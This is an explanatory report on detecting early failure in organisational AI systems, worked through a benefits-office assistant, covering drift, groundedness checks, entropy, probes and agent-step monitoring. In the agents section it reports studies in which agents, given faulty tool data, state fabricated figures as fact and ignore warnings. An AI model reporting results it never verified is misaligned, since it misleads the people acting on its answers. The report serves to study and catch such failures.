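# Detecting early failure in AI systems used by organisations: what failure looks like and how soon it can be seen

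## How an AI answer is used in an organisation, and what counts as failure

Organisations use AI systems to produce answers that people act on. The answer may be a paragraph of text, a risk score, a category or a recommendation, and the person acting on it may be a nurse, a loan officer or a customer. These answers can begin to mislead while the system keeps running normally. Detecting early failure means noticing that change soon after it begins, before many people have acted on wrong answers.

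The work belongs to what engineers call monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, define monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of an AI system that is in at least partial working operation. From three workshops and a review of 87 papers they derived six categories:

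- functionality monitoring: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operational monitoring: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors monitoring: is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- security monitoring: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance monitoring: does it adhere to the relevant laws and directives?
- large-scale impacts monitoring: does it promote human flourishing?

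Misleading answers fall mainly under functionality, user complaints and corrections under human factors, and a score that disadvantages one group across thousands of cases under large-scale impacts. Software teams already did operational monitoring before AI, and it plays a smaller part here than its maturity would suggest.

Tools for monitoring machine learning systems are often published without a formal evaluation of how well they work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and nine evaluated it in live production.

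### The path of one answer

In May 2026 the US nonprofit Code for America announced the SNAP Policy Navigator, an assistant for caseworkers who administer SNAP, the country's largest nutrition assistance programme. According to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), a caseworker types in a policy question, such as how a change in a client's income affects the benefit, and the tool answers using federal regulations, parts of state manuals, policy directives and other documents. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* links the project's timing to large changes in federal benefits policy. Such changes can also leave a document library out of date.

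A caseworker at a benefits office might ask an assistant of this sort how soon a claimant who has taken a part-time job must report the income. A search component, the retriever, picks a few passages that resemble the question from the office's document library. The software sends these passages to a language model with the question and some standing instructions, such as to answer only from the passages and in plain words. The model may first call a tool, such as a calculator for benefit amounts or a look-up in the case file. It then answers "30 days". Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. The caseworker passes the answer on, and the claimant reports her income on day 20. Some weeks later the office recalculates her payments, which is the first event that depends on whether "30 days" was right.

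Naveed and colleagues divide such a path into five layers, from preparing the input to the workflow in which people use the output. None of their 94 sources covered the whole path.

The office's assistant gives 5,000 answers a day, of which 5%, or 250, are wrong. On day 0 a change in the law cuts the reporting period from 30 days to 10, but nobody updates the document library. About 2% of all questions, 100 a day, concern this rule, and from day 0 all 100 get the old answer. If the other 4,900 answers are wrong as often as before, the office now gives 345 wrong answers a day. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.9%, while the error rate for questions about the reporting period rises from 5% to 100%.

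Five per cent is probably a generous starting point. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on 459 SNAP question scenarios, marked against criteria that policy experts validated. The best model scored 76.93% in October 2026, and scores tended to be lower on questions about recent policy changes. The models were general-purpose, with web search but no access to an agency's internal manuals, so they are only loosely comparable to a purpose-built assistant.

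### Errors, failures and the signs of them

An assistant can make 250 errors a day without having failed. The standard vocabulary of dependable computing makes a similar distinction in different terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls every departure from correct service a service failure. A dependability failure occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

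For early detection, the useful sense of "failure" is close to dependability failure. A failure is a lasting rise in the share of misleading answers, or the appearance of a new kind of misleading answer. A hundred answers a day that are wrong about the reporting period in the same way are a failure, whereas one wrong answer about housing costs is an ordinary error. The onset is when the failure begins, which people usually learn only in hindsight. In the office, the onset is day 0, but the staff may not work out that date until somebody opens the new legislation. The detection delay is the number of days or answers between the onset and the alarm or report that reveals the failure. A false alarm is an alarm that sounds when no failure has begun.

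To know whether an answer was right, somebody needs a label, which is a trusted judgement or a recorded outcome. A supervisor produces a label by looking up the current law and marking an answer "wrong", and an appeal body produces one by overturning a decision. Labels are scarce. Rao and colleagues cite research that found them "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment.

Without labels, staff have to rely on indicators. A lead indicator changes before harm occurs or an error is confirmed. For example, caseworkers may begin to reject the assistant's answers about reporting periods before any claimant has acted on them. A lagging indicator, such as the number of successful appeals, changes only after one of these has happened. Lagging indicators tend to be more trustworthy, since a caseworker may reject an answer for many reasons, including misremembering the rule.

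### Four causes

Two of the causes have a compact statistical description. Let X stand for a question together with its accompanying data, and y for the right answer. *Frouros* (2022), the description of a software library for drift detection, splits their joint probability in the usual way:

P(X, y) = P(y | X) · P(X)

Here P(X) is how often each question comes up, and P(y | X) is which answer is right for it. Input drift is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(y | X). Usage varies, so readers should check how each paper defines these terms. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), for example, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint probability of X and y, which would include both.

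**The inputs change.** *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customer base shifts over the years. In the benefits office, a large employer might close and send in hundreds of people who are now self-employed. The right answer to each question stays the same, but the assistant now gets more questions about self-employment, which it may handle badly. Input drift can be harmless if the system handles the new mix as well as the old one.

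**The world changes.** The new reporting period is concept drift, because the same question now has a different right answer. The drift is local, as *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) uses the term, because it affects only one region of the inputs. Such a change is hard to detect because, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out, the data before and after it can have the same distribution when the labels are left out. On day 1, claimants ask about the reporting period in the same words as the week before, and the assistant gives the same reply.

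**A component changes.** The supplier replaces the model with a new version, or somebody edits the instructions, reorganises the library or updates the serving software. The organisation may not hear of a change made on the supplier's side. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists version drift among fifteen hidden failure modes and discusses regressions caused by updates.

**People use the system differently.** Suppose the office designed its assistant for trained caseworkers and then opens it to the public. The answers stay the same, but more of them mislead because a claimant reads "household" in its everyday sense, while a caseworker knew the legal one. Participants in the NIST workshops used the term "interpretive drift" for users changing their behaviour as they get used to a system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds automation bias, the habit of relying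 on a machine's output over one's own judgement. This habit increases the damage from each wrong answer, even if the number of wrong answers stays the same.

The causes can combine. The failure in the office happened because the world changed and one component, the library, did not. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a practical reason to distinguish the causes. An out-of-date document index and a silent model update both look like "the model gave a wrong answer", but they need different repairs.

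### Why software health measures miss all four

Uptime is the share of time in which a system responds, and response time is how long a response takes. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish timing failures, in which the service arrives too early or too late, from content failures, in which the information is wrong. Health measures such as uptime and response time detect late and missing answers, but they don't detect content failures such as a misleading answer that arrives on time.

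According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, the monitoring system counts a request as a success if it returns the web's standard success code, "200 OK", within the permitted time, whatever the text contains. This test would miss all four causes. A badly answered question about self-employment takes no longer than a well answered one, and the old reporting period loads as fast as the new one would. A new model version may well change the average response time slightly, but a faster answer is no more likely to be right. The page also loads correctly for members of the public who misread "household".

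Cloud engineers met a version of this problem before language models came into use. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes virtual machines at Microsoft that had severe network trouble while the program managing them kept receiving a regular "alive" signal by another route. The program registered the machines as healthy, and no recovery began until a user reported the issue. The paper calls this differential observability, meaning that a system's user sees a failure that the system's own detector misses. According to the paper, gray failures often grow until something stops working altogether, and then the detector registers them too. The benefits assistant can give out the old reporting period for years without crashing, so a detector that registers only complete breakdowns would miss the error.

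The frequency of silent failures is harder to establish. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. The sample is small, was assembled by one independent researcher, and excludes failures that nobody noticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a single personal-assistant system. Each stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated checks kept passing. Wu selected incidents that had a silent phase, so they show how long silence can last but not how often it occurs.

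### Visible at the point of answer, or only downstream

A failure is visible at the point of answer if somebody could recognise it from the question, the answer and the material available at the time. It is visible only downstream if it shows up after someone has acted on the answer and the consequences have appeared. Which detection methods can work depends on which kind of failure it is, though the line between the two is not always clear, as four cases show.

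An invented citation is one of the easiest failures to see. If the assistant supports its answer with a section of the regulations that does not exist, anyone who looks the section up will find out within a minute, but people often do not look. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 US court filings that contain invented citations, and the number is growing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify citations from AI, while 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

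The benefits office's assistant faithfully quotes an outdated rule. A caseworker who opens the source document finds "30 days", exactly as the assistant answered. The answer also passes a groundedness check, which tests whether the supplied documents support it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how strongly models follow such documents, using 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. On questions that a model answered correctly with no document, adding one outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With an explicit instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. The office's case is worse in one respect, because a rule that changed this week is in no model's training data and the model has no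 correct answer of its own to fall back on. It is therefore reasonable to assume that all 100 answers go wrong.

An answer that omits something important may still be true in every sentence. For example, the assistant gives the right reporting period but leaves out that the claimant must report in writing. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, write that omissions are difficult to check because missing information leaves no text to inspect. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, write that evaluations now find omissions to be the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records.

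Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judge models (AI models that grade another system's output) can detect omissions. They built pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single planted error and recorded how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. Physicians in a separate study, which Fox and colleagues cite, caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a judge model can miss a failure that a doctor sees.

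The biased risk score is the hardest of the four to detect. Suppose the office also scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of fraud, and the score runs too high for people from one district. A caseworker who sees a 72 has nothing to compare it with. Rao and colleagues quote the worry that such harm may be spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Overall accuracy may not reveal it either, since Naveed and colleagues note that a model's accuracy can stay stable while outcomes for a protected group get worse. The office can compare average scores between districts from the first week, but a gap could reflect a real difference in fraud, and the office needs the results of investigations to tell.

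| Failure | With the answer alone | With the assistant's own documents as well | With current law or full knowledge of the case | With many answers and their outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Rarely visible | Visible, if the source should be among them | Visible | Visible, late |
| Outdated rule, quoted faithfully | Not visible | Not visible | Visible | Visible, late |
| Omission | Rarely visible | Visible to a reader who asks what ought to be there | Visible | Sometimes visible |
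| Biased risk score | Not visible | Not visible | Rarely visible | Visible |

Whether a failure is visible at the point of answer therefore depends on what the observer knows as much as on the answer. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document at two dates, one while its rule still applied and one after the rule had lapsed. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. When the researchers also stated when the rule had stopped applying, the larger models could recognise the document as out of date and almost always switched to the current answer. One did so in all 50 cases.

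Bajaj makes a related distinction between incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, and structural blindness, where no available signal could reveal the failure. The outdated rule is a case of incidental blindness, because the new law is public and somebody could compare the library with it on day 0. The biased score is a case of structural blindness until enough outcomes have come in.

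### Four stretches of delay

The time from onset to correction has four parts, and different things lengthen each of them.

Between onset and first trace, the failure exists but has left no sign that a given observer could recognise. A lawyer with the new act open could recognise the first wrong answer on day 0, so that answer is already a trace. A manager who sees only appeals has no trace until a claimant who reported on day 20 receives a penalty and contests it.

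Between the first trace of a failure and the alarm, either nobody has read the evidence or it is too faint to stand out. Of the office's 5,000 answers a day, 100 are new errors and about 245 are wrong for other reasons. Once the method of checking is fixed, the time an alarm needs in such conditions can be calculated.

After an alarm, somebody has to check whether it is genuine. In the office, that means retrieving the answers in question and comparing them with the law. An organisation that has appointed nobody to do this can lose weeks, even when the alarm is genuine.

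Between confirmation and correction, the office repairs the system. Detection delay in the narrow sense ended with the alarm, but claimants are affected by the whole period of incorrect service, which Avižienis and colleagues call an outage. The repair can fail if the office adds the new rule to the library but leaves the old one in place, because the retriever may still pick the old one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", a question resembles both versions almost equally. Even a successful repair protects only the people who ask afterwards. If the correction comes on day 30, about 3,000 answers with the old reporting period have already gone out, and the office has to work out who received them.

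## Checks on a single answer as it is given

Once the office's assistant drafts an answer, its software has the question, the passages the retriever picked, the draft and sometimes figures from inside the model. The software may have a second or two to check the draft before the caseworker sees it. The checks range from fixed rules, which need almost no computation, to asking the model the same question again. Each check produces a verdict or a score, and the office chooses the score at which it flags an answer.

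Most studies report the quality of such a score as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To plan its work, an office also needs to know the detection rate and the false-positive rate at its chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags. A false positive concerns a single answer, unlike a false alarm, which concerns the whole system.

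### Rules and citations

Ordinary code can test whether a reply has the required form, whether a benefit amount lies between zero and the legal maximum, and whether a date exists. It can also look up every cited section in the document library and block a reply if a section is missing. This catches most invented citations immediately. A second test has to compare the cited text with the sentence it supposedly supports, because the lookup does not catch real sections cited for the wrong thing, such as a section on housing costs cited for a sentence about reporting periods.

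*AuditKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for evaluating language models that includes seven checks of this kind for regulated settings such as banking. The checks run without a model and test, among other things, whether the documents were current on the date of the decision, whether the search stayed within the user's access rights, and whether the citations exist and support the answer. Each check returns a score or "unknown".

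The relevant test for the office's outdated rule is whether a document is still current. This test needs a versioned copy of the library that records when each document stopped applying. Nobody has recorded that date for the page on reporting periods, so the test would still treat the page as valid.

### Groundedness

A groundedness check compares an answer with the documents that the model received. The usual procedure splits the answer into single statements, compares each one with the retrieved passages, and calculates the share with support:

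groundedness = supported statements / all statements

Suppose the assistant tells a claimant that payments continue for four weeks abroad, that she must inform the office before leaving, and that payments restart automatically on her return. If the passages support the first two statements but contain nothing about the third, the score is 2/3. An office that requires every statement to be supported would hold this answer back.

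Products differ in how they make the comparison. According to *GSAR* (2026), the evaluation library RAGAS uses a judge model to assess each statement, while Vectara's HHEM is a trained classifier that gives one verdict on the text. It also matters how a check treats a statement that the passages neither support nor contradict; *AuditKIT* counts it as a failure.

The choice of checker makes a large difference. *Deepchecks* (2026), a vendor's comparison of its own product with two others, reports an AUROC of 0.86 for its checker on samples from TRUE, a collection of 11 manually annotated datasets. RAGAS scored 0.65 and LangSmith 0.63, both with GPT-4o as the judge. On biomedical questions the three were much closer, at 0.84, 0.80 and 0.78 respectively. A buyer should be sceptical of the vendor's lead, but RAGAS's score differed by 0.15 between the two datasets, which is a good reason to test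 a checker on the office's own documents.

An incomplete log can also make the result wrong. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI framework for research groups, compared the groundedness of the framework's answers with that of a simpler pipeline's and at first found no difference on two models. The log had omitted passages retrieved at some stages, so the judge model could not confirm statements based on them. The difference appeared once the log was complete.

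Tests of these checkers usually create errors by breaking the match between answer and document. *LatentAudit* (2026), for example, replaces the retrieved passages with contradictory ones, with passages on a similar topic from the wrong source, or with incomplete ones. A good score means that the checker can find a mismatch, but these tests don't measure whether it can catch an answer that is wrong because the document it matches is wrong.

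### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Many suppliers let customers see the highest of these probabilities. If "four" had a probability of 0.95 in "four weeks", hardly any other token was likely at that point, whereas a probability of 0.40 would mean that several others were plausible.

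Perplexity summarises these figures over a whole answer of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log pₜ )

Here pₜ is the probability of the token the model produced at position t. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a perplexity of about 1.41, and three tokens with probabilities of 1 would give a perplexity of 1. Token entropy measures the spread of probability over all the candidate tokens at each position, including those the model did not produce.

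Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested 17 such summaries as signs of a wrong answer to mathematics and science questions. None was reliably the best. For the open model GPT-OSS 20B, the sum of the entropies over the answer reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one mathematics benchmark. Perplexity scored 0.41 on the same benchmark, worse than chance, and 0.76 on a harder one. An office that tested perplexity only on the harder benchmark would not have known that, on the other, it tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. The scores are noisy for one answer, but averaging them over many answers removes much of the noise.

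Token probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model might split its probability between "four weeks" and "28 days", so that each gets a low figure even though they mean the same thing.

### Agreement among repeated answers and semantic entropy

Self-agreement methods have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compare the answers. The widely used SelfCheckGPT tests whether the extra answers support or contradict the first. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

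Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, gives the formula for K answers that fall into M groups:

pₖ = |Cₖ| / K

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, summed over k = 1 to M

|Cₖ| is the number of answers in group k, so pₖ is the group's share of all the answers.

Suppose the assistant's library has nothing on how long a claimant may stay abroad, and five attempts give "four weeks", "28 days", "up to four weeks", "six weeks" and "no more than six weeks". The first three have one meaning and the last two another. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and with natural logarithms

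H = −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) ≈ 0.31 + 0.37 ≈ 0.67

H would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five had different meanings. A method that compared exact wording would treat these as five different answers and give the maximum of 1.61, overstating the disagreement.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the method widely known. The paper targets confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten sampled answers per question, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning. The main version weights each group by the model's probabilities, but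 simply counting the answers in each group, as in the example, worked about as well.

Later results are mixed. *BEACON* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.595 on its own benchmark and a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579. But *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found repeated sampling clearly useful. A classifier using only what users can see in a confident answer separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. Agreement among five sampled answers beat the best signal that takes little computation by 0.19 on factual questions and by 0.11 on reasoning problems.

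The length of the answer explains part of the variation. A short reply has one meaning to compare, but a page of advice contains many statements that may only partly agree. Farquhar and colleagues handled longer texts by splitting them into claims and generating questions for each claim. Even then, errors later in a text can be harder to find, because once a model has invented a fact, the sentences that build on it are more consistent. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabricated claim in a run with those that directly followed it. The later claims had 28–34% lower semantic entropy and were nearly four times as numerous.

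Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computing. Generating five extra answers to each of the office's 5,000 daily questions would add 25,000 calls to the model every day.

### Probes inside the model

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model is making something up. In its simplest, linear form it calculates

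p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model computes the hidden state anyway, so the probe adds almost no time and can flag a word as the model produces it.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. A separate model with web search supplied the labels. The researchers also built a stronger version, which they call a LoRA probe, by adding small trainable components to the model itself. They then set each method to flag 10% of the genuine details and measured what share of the invented ones it caught. For Llama-3.3-70B the detection rates were as follows:

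| Signal | General long answers (LongFact) | Long medical answers (HealthBench) | Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 24% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| LoRA probe | 72% | 71% | 95% |

The probes are much better than the uncertainty measures, especially on long answers, but their labels were imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

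An organisation that rents a closed model normally has no access to its hidden states. But probes also worked on text from other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02–0.04 in AUROC, so the organisation could pass its supplier's answers through an open model and probe that one, though it would have to run a second model.

For answers based on retrieved documents, the advantage of probes is smaller. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. One dataset, RAGTruth, covers retrieval-augmented generation, the arrangement that the office uses. The AUROC of five of the detectors on it was:

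| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Agreement (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did as well here as agreement among five samples. SAPLMA is one of the better probes, and several other probes did worse than perplexity. The models tested are small and the labels came from a model (GPT-4o-mini), so the ranking may not hold for the systems organisations now buy. The differences between the columns still suggest that a detector needs retesting whenever the underlying model changes.

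### Agents and the record of steps

An AI agent works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as databases, calculators and web services. Suppose a caseworker asks an agent for a household's earnings over three months. The agent queries the payroll database, which returns only two of the months and no error message. The agent adds the two correctly and reports the total clearly, so the caseworker can't tell from the final message that a month is missing.

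Naveed and colleagues list other problems that may not show in a final response, including invalid arguments to a tool, a task the agent only partly completed, and a correct answer reached through an unsafe action. To find these, someone has to examine the record of steps, which contains each call, its arguments and its result.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measures how often tool faults lead to wrong answers. Four agents worked on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, with a fault planned for each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6–26% of these runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one case, a file returned only half its rows and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

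The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, compared with 15% when the operating system refused access to a file. In 78% of the runs where access was refused, the agent reported no result or admitted that it could not get the data. Agents rarely repeated a call that had returned damaged data, because the call appeared to have succeeded.

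*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar gap with six other agent configurations. The agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nobody had introduced one. Instructing the agents to check each result made no measurable difference.

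Some checks need the record of an agent's steps as well as its final message. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that extracts the main figures from an answer and sends the answer back if none of them appears in any tool's output. It also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows that the agent retrieved, and a second model reviews the steps after an error. With the monitor, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Failures from incomplete data fell by a smaller proportion, from 38.3% to 32.1%. An answer that covers only two months of earnings can pass these checks because both figures are in the database's output and their sum is right.

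Extra queries can expose some of these cases. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research services that programs can query, and found that 11 of them answered at least one plausible mistake with a normal-looking wrong result. Most ignored a misspelled filter and counted everything. The paper's system, SilentGuard, checks results against arithmetic that must hold for any correct service. Say the office has 4,000 claims from its northern district and the agent asks how many of them are open. A second query asks how many are not open, and the two counts must add up to 4,000. A service that ignores the filter returns 4,000 both times, and the total of 8,000 reveals the error.

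Skipped steps are easier to find if someone has defined which steps are compulsory. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) applied two rules to agents that extract values from technical datasheets. One flags runs in which the agent never opened the document with its navigation tool, and the other flags runs without a cross-check. The rules found every silent failure the researchers had planted, including all 32 with GPT-5.1, but these were exactly the kind of failure the rules describe. When the researchers gave an agent the wrong datasheet, it could still satisfy both rules by navigating and cross-checking as usual.

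### Wrong, stable and well supported

After the law changes, the question about the reporting period, the page the retriever finds, the model and the answer "30 days" all stay the same. Any check that uses only these must give the same result as before, apart from random variation between samples, so the answer still passes even though it is now wrong.

The answer passes the citation and groundedness checks, and would also do well on the others. The model gives "30" a high probability because the page contains it and the model probably also met the old rule in training. Five samples all mean 30 days, so the semantic entropy is 0. A probe trained to detect inventions would not flag the answer, because the model did not invent it. If the assistant works as an agent, the record shows a successful search, an opened document and a completed cross-check.

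These checks detect answers that lack support or vary between attempts. They miss a wrong answer that is stable and backed by a bad source. Farquhar acknowledged the limit for semantic entropy in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

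Stable errors also occur without any document. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question in a large set of trivia and science questions, and separated errors that stayed the same (stable) from those that changed. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on changing errors and 0.36–0.54 on stable ones. The AUROC for token probabilities fell from 0.65–0.86 on changing errors to 0.46–0.63 on stable ones. It fell least for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Larger models made far fewer changing errors but about as many stable ones.

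Many current models reason before answering, which seems to make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. With reasoning on, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem agreed was higher in all ten comparisons, rising from 0.38 to 0.51 for an 8-billion-parameter model on a mathematics benchmark. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors considerably, so users are better off overall, but a wrong answer that does get through is more likely to be one the model gives repeatedly.

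A second model can help catch errors that come from the first model's training. A large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong, and Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a probe on a second model. This would do little for the benefits office, because a second model that receives the same outdated page will probably also answer "30 days".

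### Abstaining and handing over to a person

Once a check flags an answer, the system can show it with a warning, withhold it and say that it can't answer, or pass the question to a person. This choice affects the outcome as much as the quality of the check does.

Warnings work poorly when given to another model. In experiments by Dip and colleagues, seven open models without any protection gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. When SilentGuard's arithmetic check failed and the software only warned the model, 70.1% of runs still gave wrong counts. Many models mentioned the warning but gave the number anyway. A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced the error rate to 18.2% on average, with a range of 0% to 59% across models. When the software withheld the suspect number, the error rate was 1.7%, and accuracy on tasks without faults remained at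 84.9%.

These results depend on a check that proves the number wrong. On new types of fault, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Most checks provide weaker evidence, so withholding answers that fail them also removes some correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a model directly whether an answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers the model rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

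Researchers describe this trade-off with two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In a mix of tasks where a quarter had a silent fault, SilentGuard answered 67% of the tasks with a risk of 3.3%, compared with 24.6% without protection. Obeso and colleagues had a less favourable result when they stopped a model as soon as a probe's score crossed a threshold, because reducing errors meaningfully meant giving up about half of the correct answers.

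Suppose the benefits office uses a check that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, roughly what the best probes achieved on individual details in long answers. Before the law changes, 250 of the assistant's 5,000 daily answers are wrong. The check flags 175 of these and 475 of the 4,750 right answers, so caseworkers have to answer 650 questions themselves. Of the 4,350 answers the assistant still gives, 75 are wrong, so the share of wrong answers falls from 5% to 1.7%.

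About 27% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 1% of all answers were wrong, the same check would flag 35 wrong answers and 495 right ones, so less than 7% of the flagged answers would be wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports the same problem with monitors of agents' runs. It recommends using the scores to decide which runs a person reviews first, since most flags will be mistaken when failures are rare.

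The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a needless handover takes a caseworker 5 minutes and a wrong answer takes 120 minutes to put right later, handing over saves time whenever the probability of an error exceeds 5/120, or about 4%. This calculation requires a score that corresponds to a real probability, and it leaves out the harm an error does to the claimant. It also assumes that the caseworker will get the answer right, but a caseworker who consults the same library will get the reporting period wrong.

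After the law changes, the check flags outdated answers at the same rate as right ones, so it catches only about 10 of the 100 each day. It also flags about 172 of the 245 other wrong answers and 465 of the 4,655 right ones. Caseworkers therefore receive about 647 questions a day, almost the same number as before, while the share of wrong answers among those the assistant still gives rises from 1.7% to 3.8%. The ten outdated answers are flagged by chance, and a caseworker will discover the failure only by looking up the current law.

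## Watching for change without knowing which answers are right

Software can detect changes in a system's answers by recording a few facts about every question and answer, such as the topic, the length and the model's confidence. It compares a recent period with a reference period in which the system worked acceptably. This can reveal differences between this week's answers and last month's that checks on single answers cannot show. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, so the benefits office can include all 5,000 answers a day, whereas its supervisors could grade only a small share of them.

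### Comparing a reference period with a recent one

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, reports that two statistics have become standard in tools for monitoring these models. The tools use the population stability index (PSI) for categories, such as the topic of a question, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous quantities, such as the length of an answer.

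The PSI adds up the changes in each category's share:

PSI = Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ) · ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of category j in the reference period and qⱼ is its share in the recent one. A category with an unchanged share contributes nothing, and every other category contributes a positive amount, whether it grew or shrank. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives the example of a bank's chatbot that receives 5,000 questions in each of two weeks:

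| Topic | Last week | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 25% | 33% | 0.0222 |
| Blocked card | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Transfer | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| Billing | 18% | 15% | 0.0055 |
| Other | 15% | 12% | 0.0067 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0365 |

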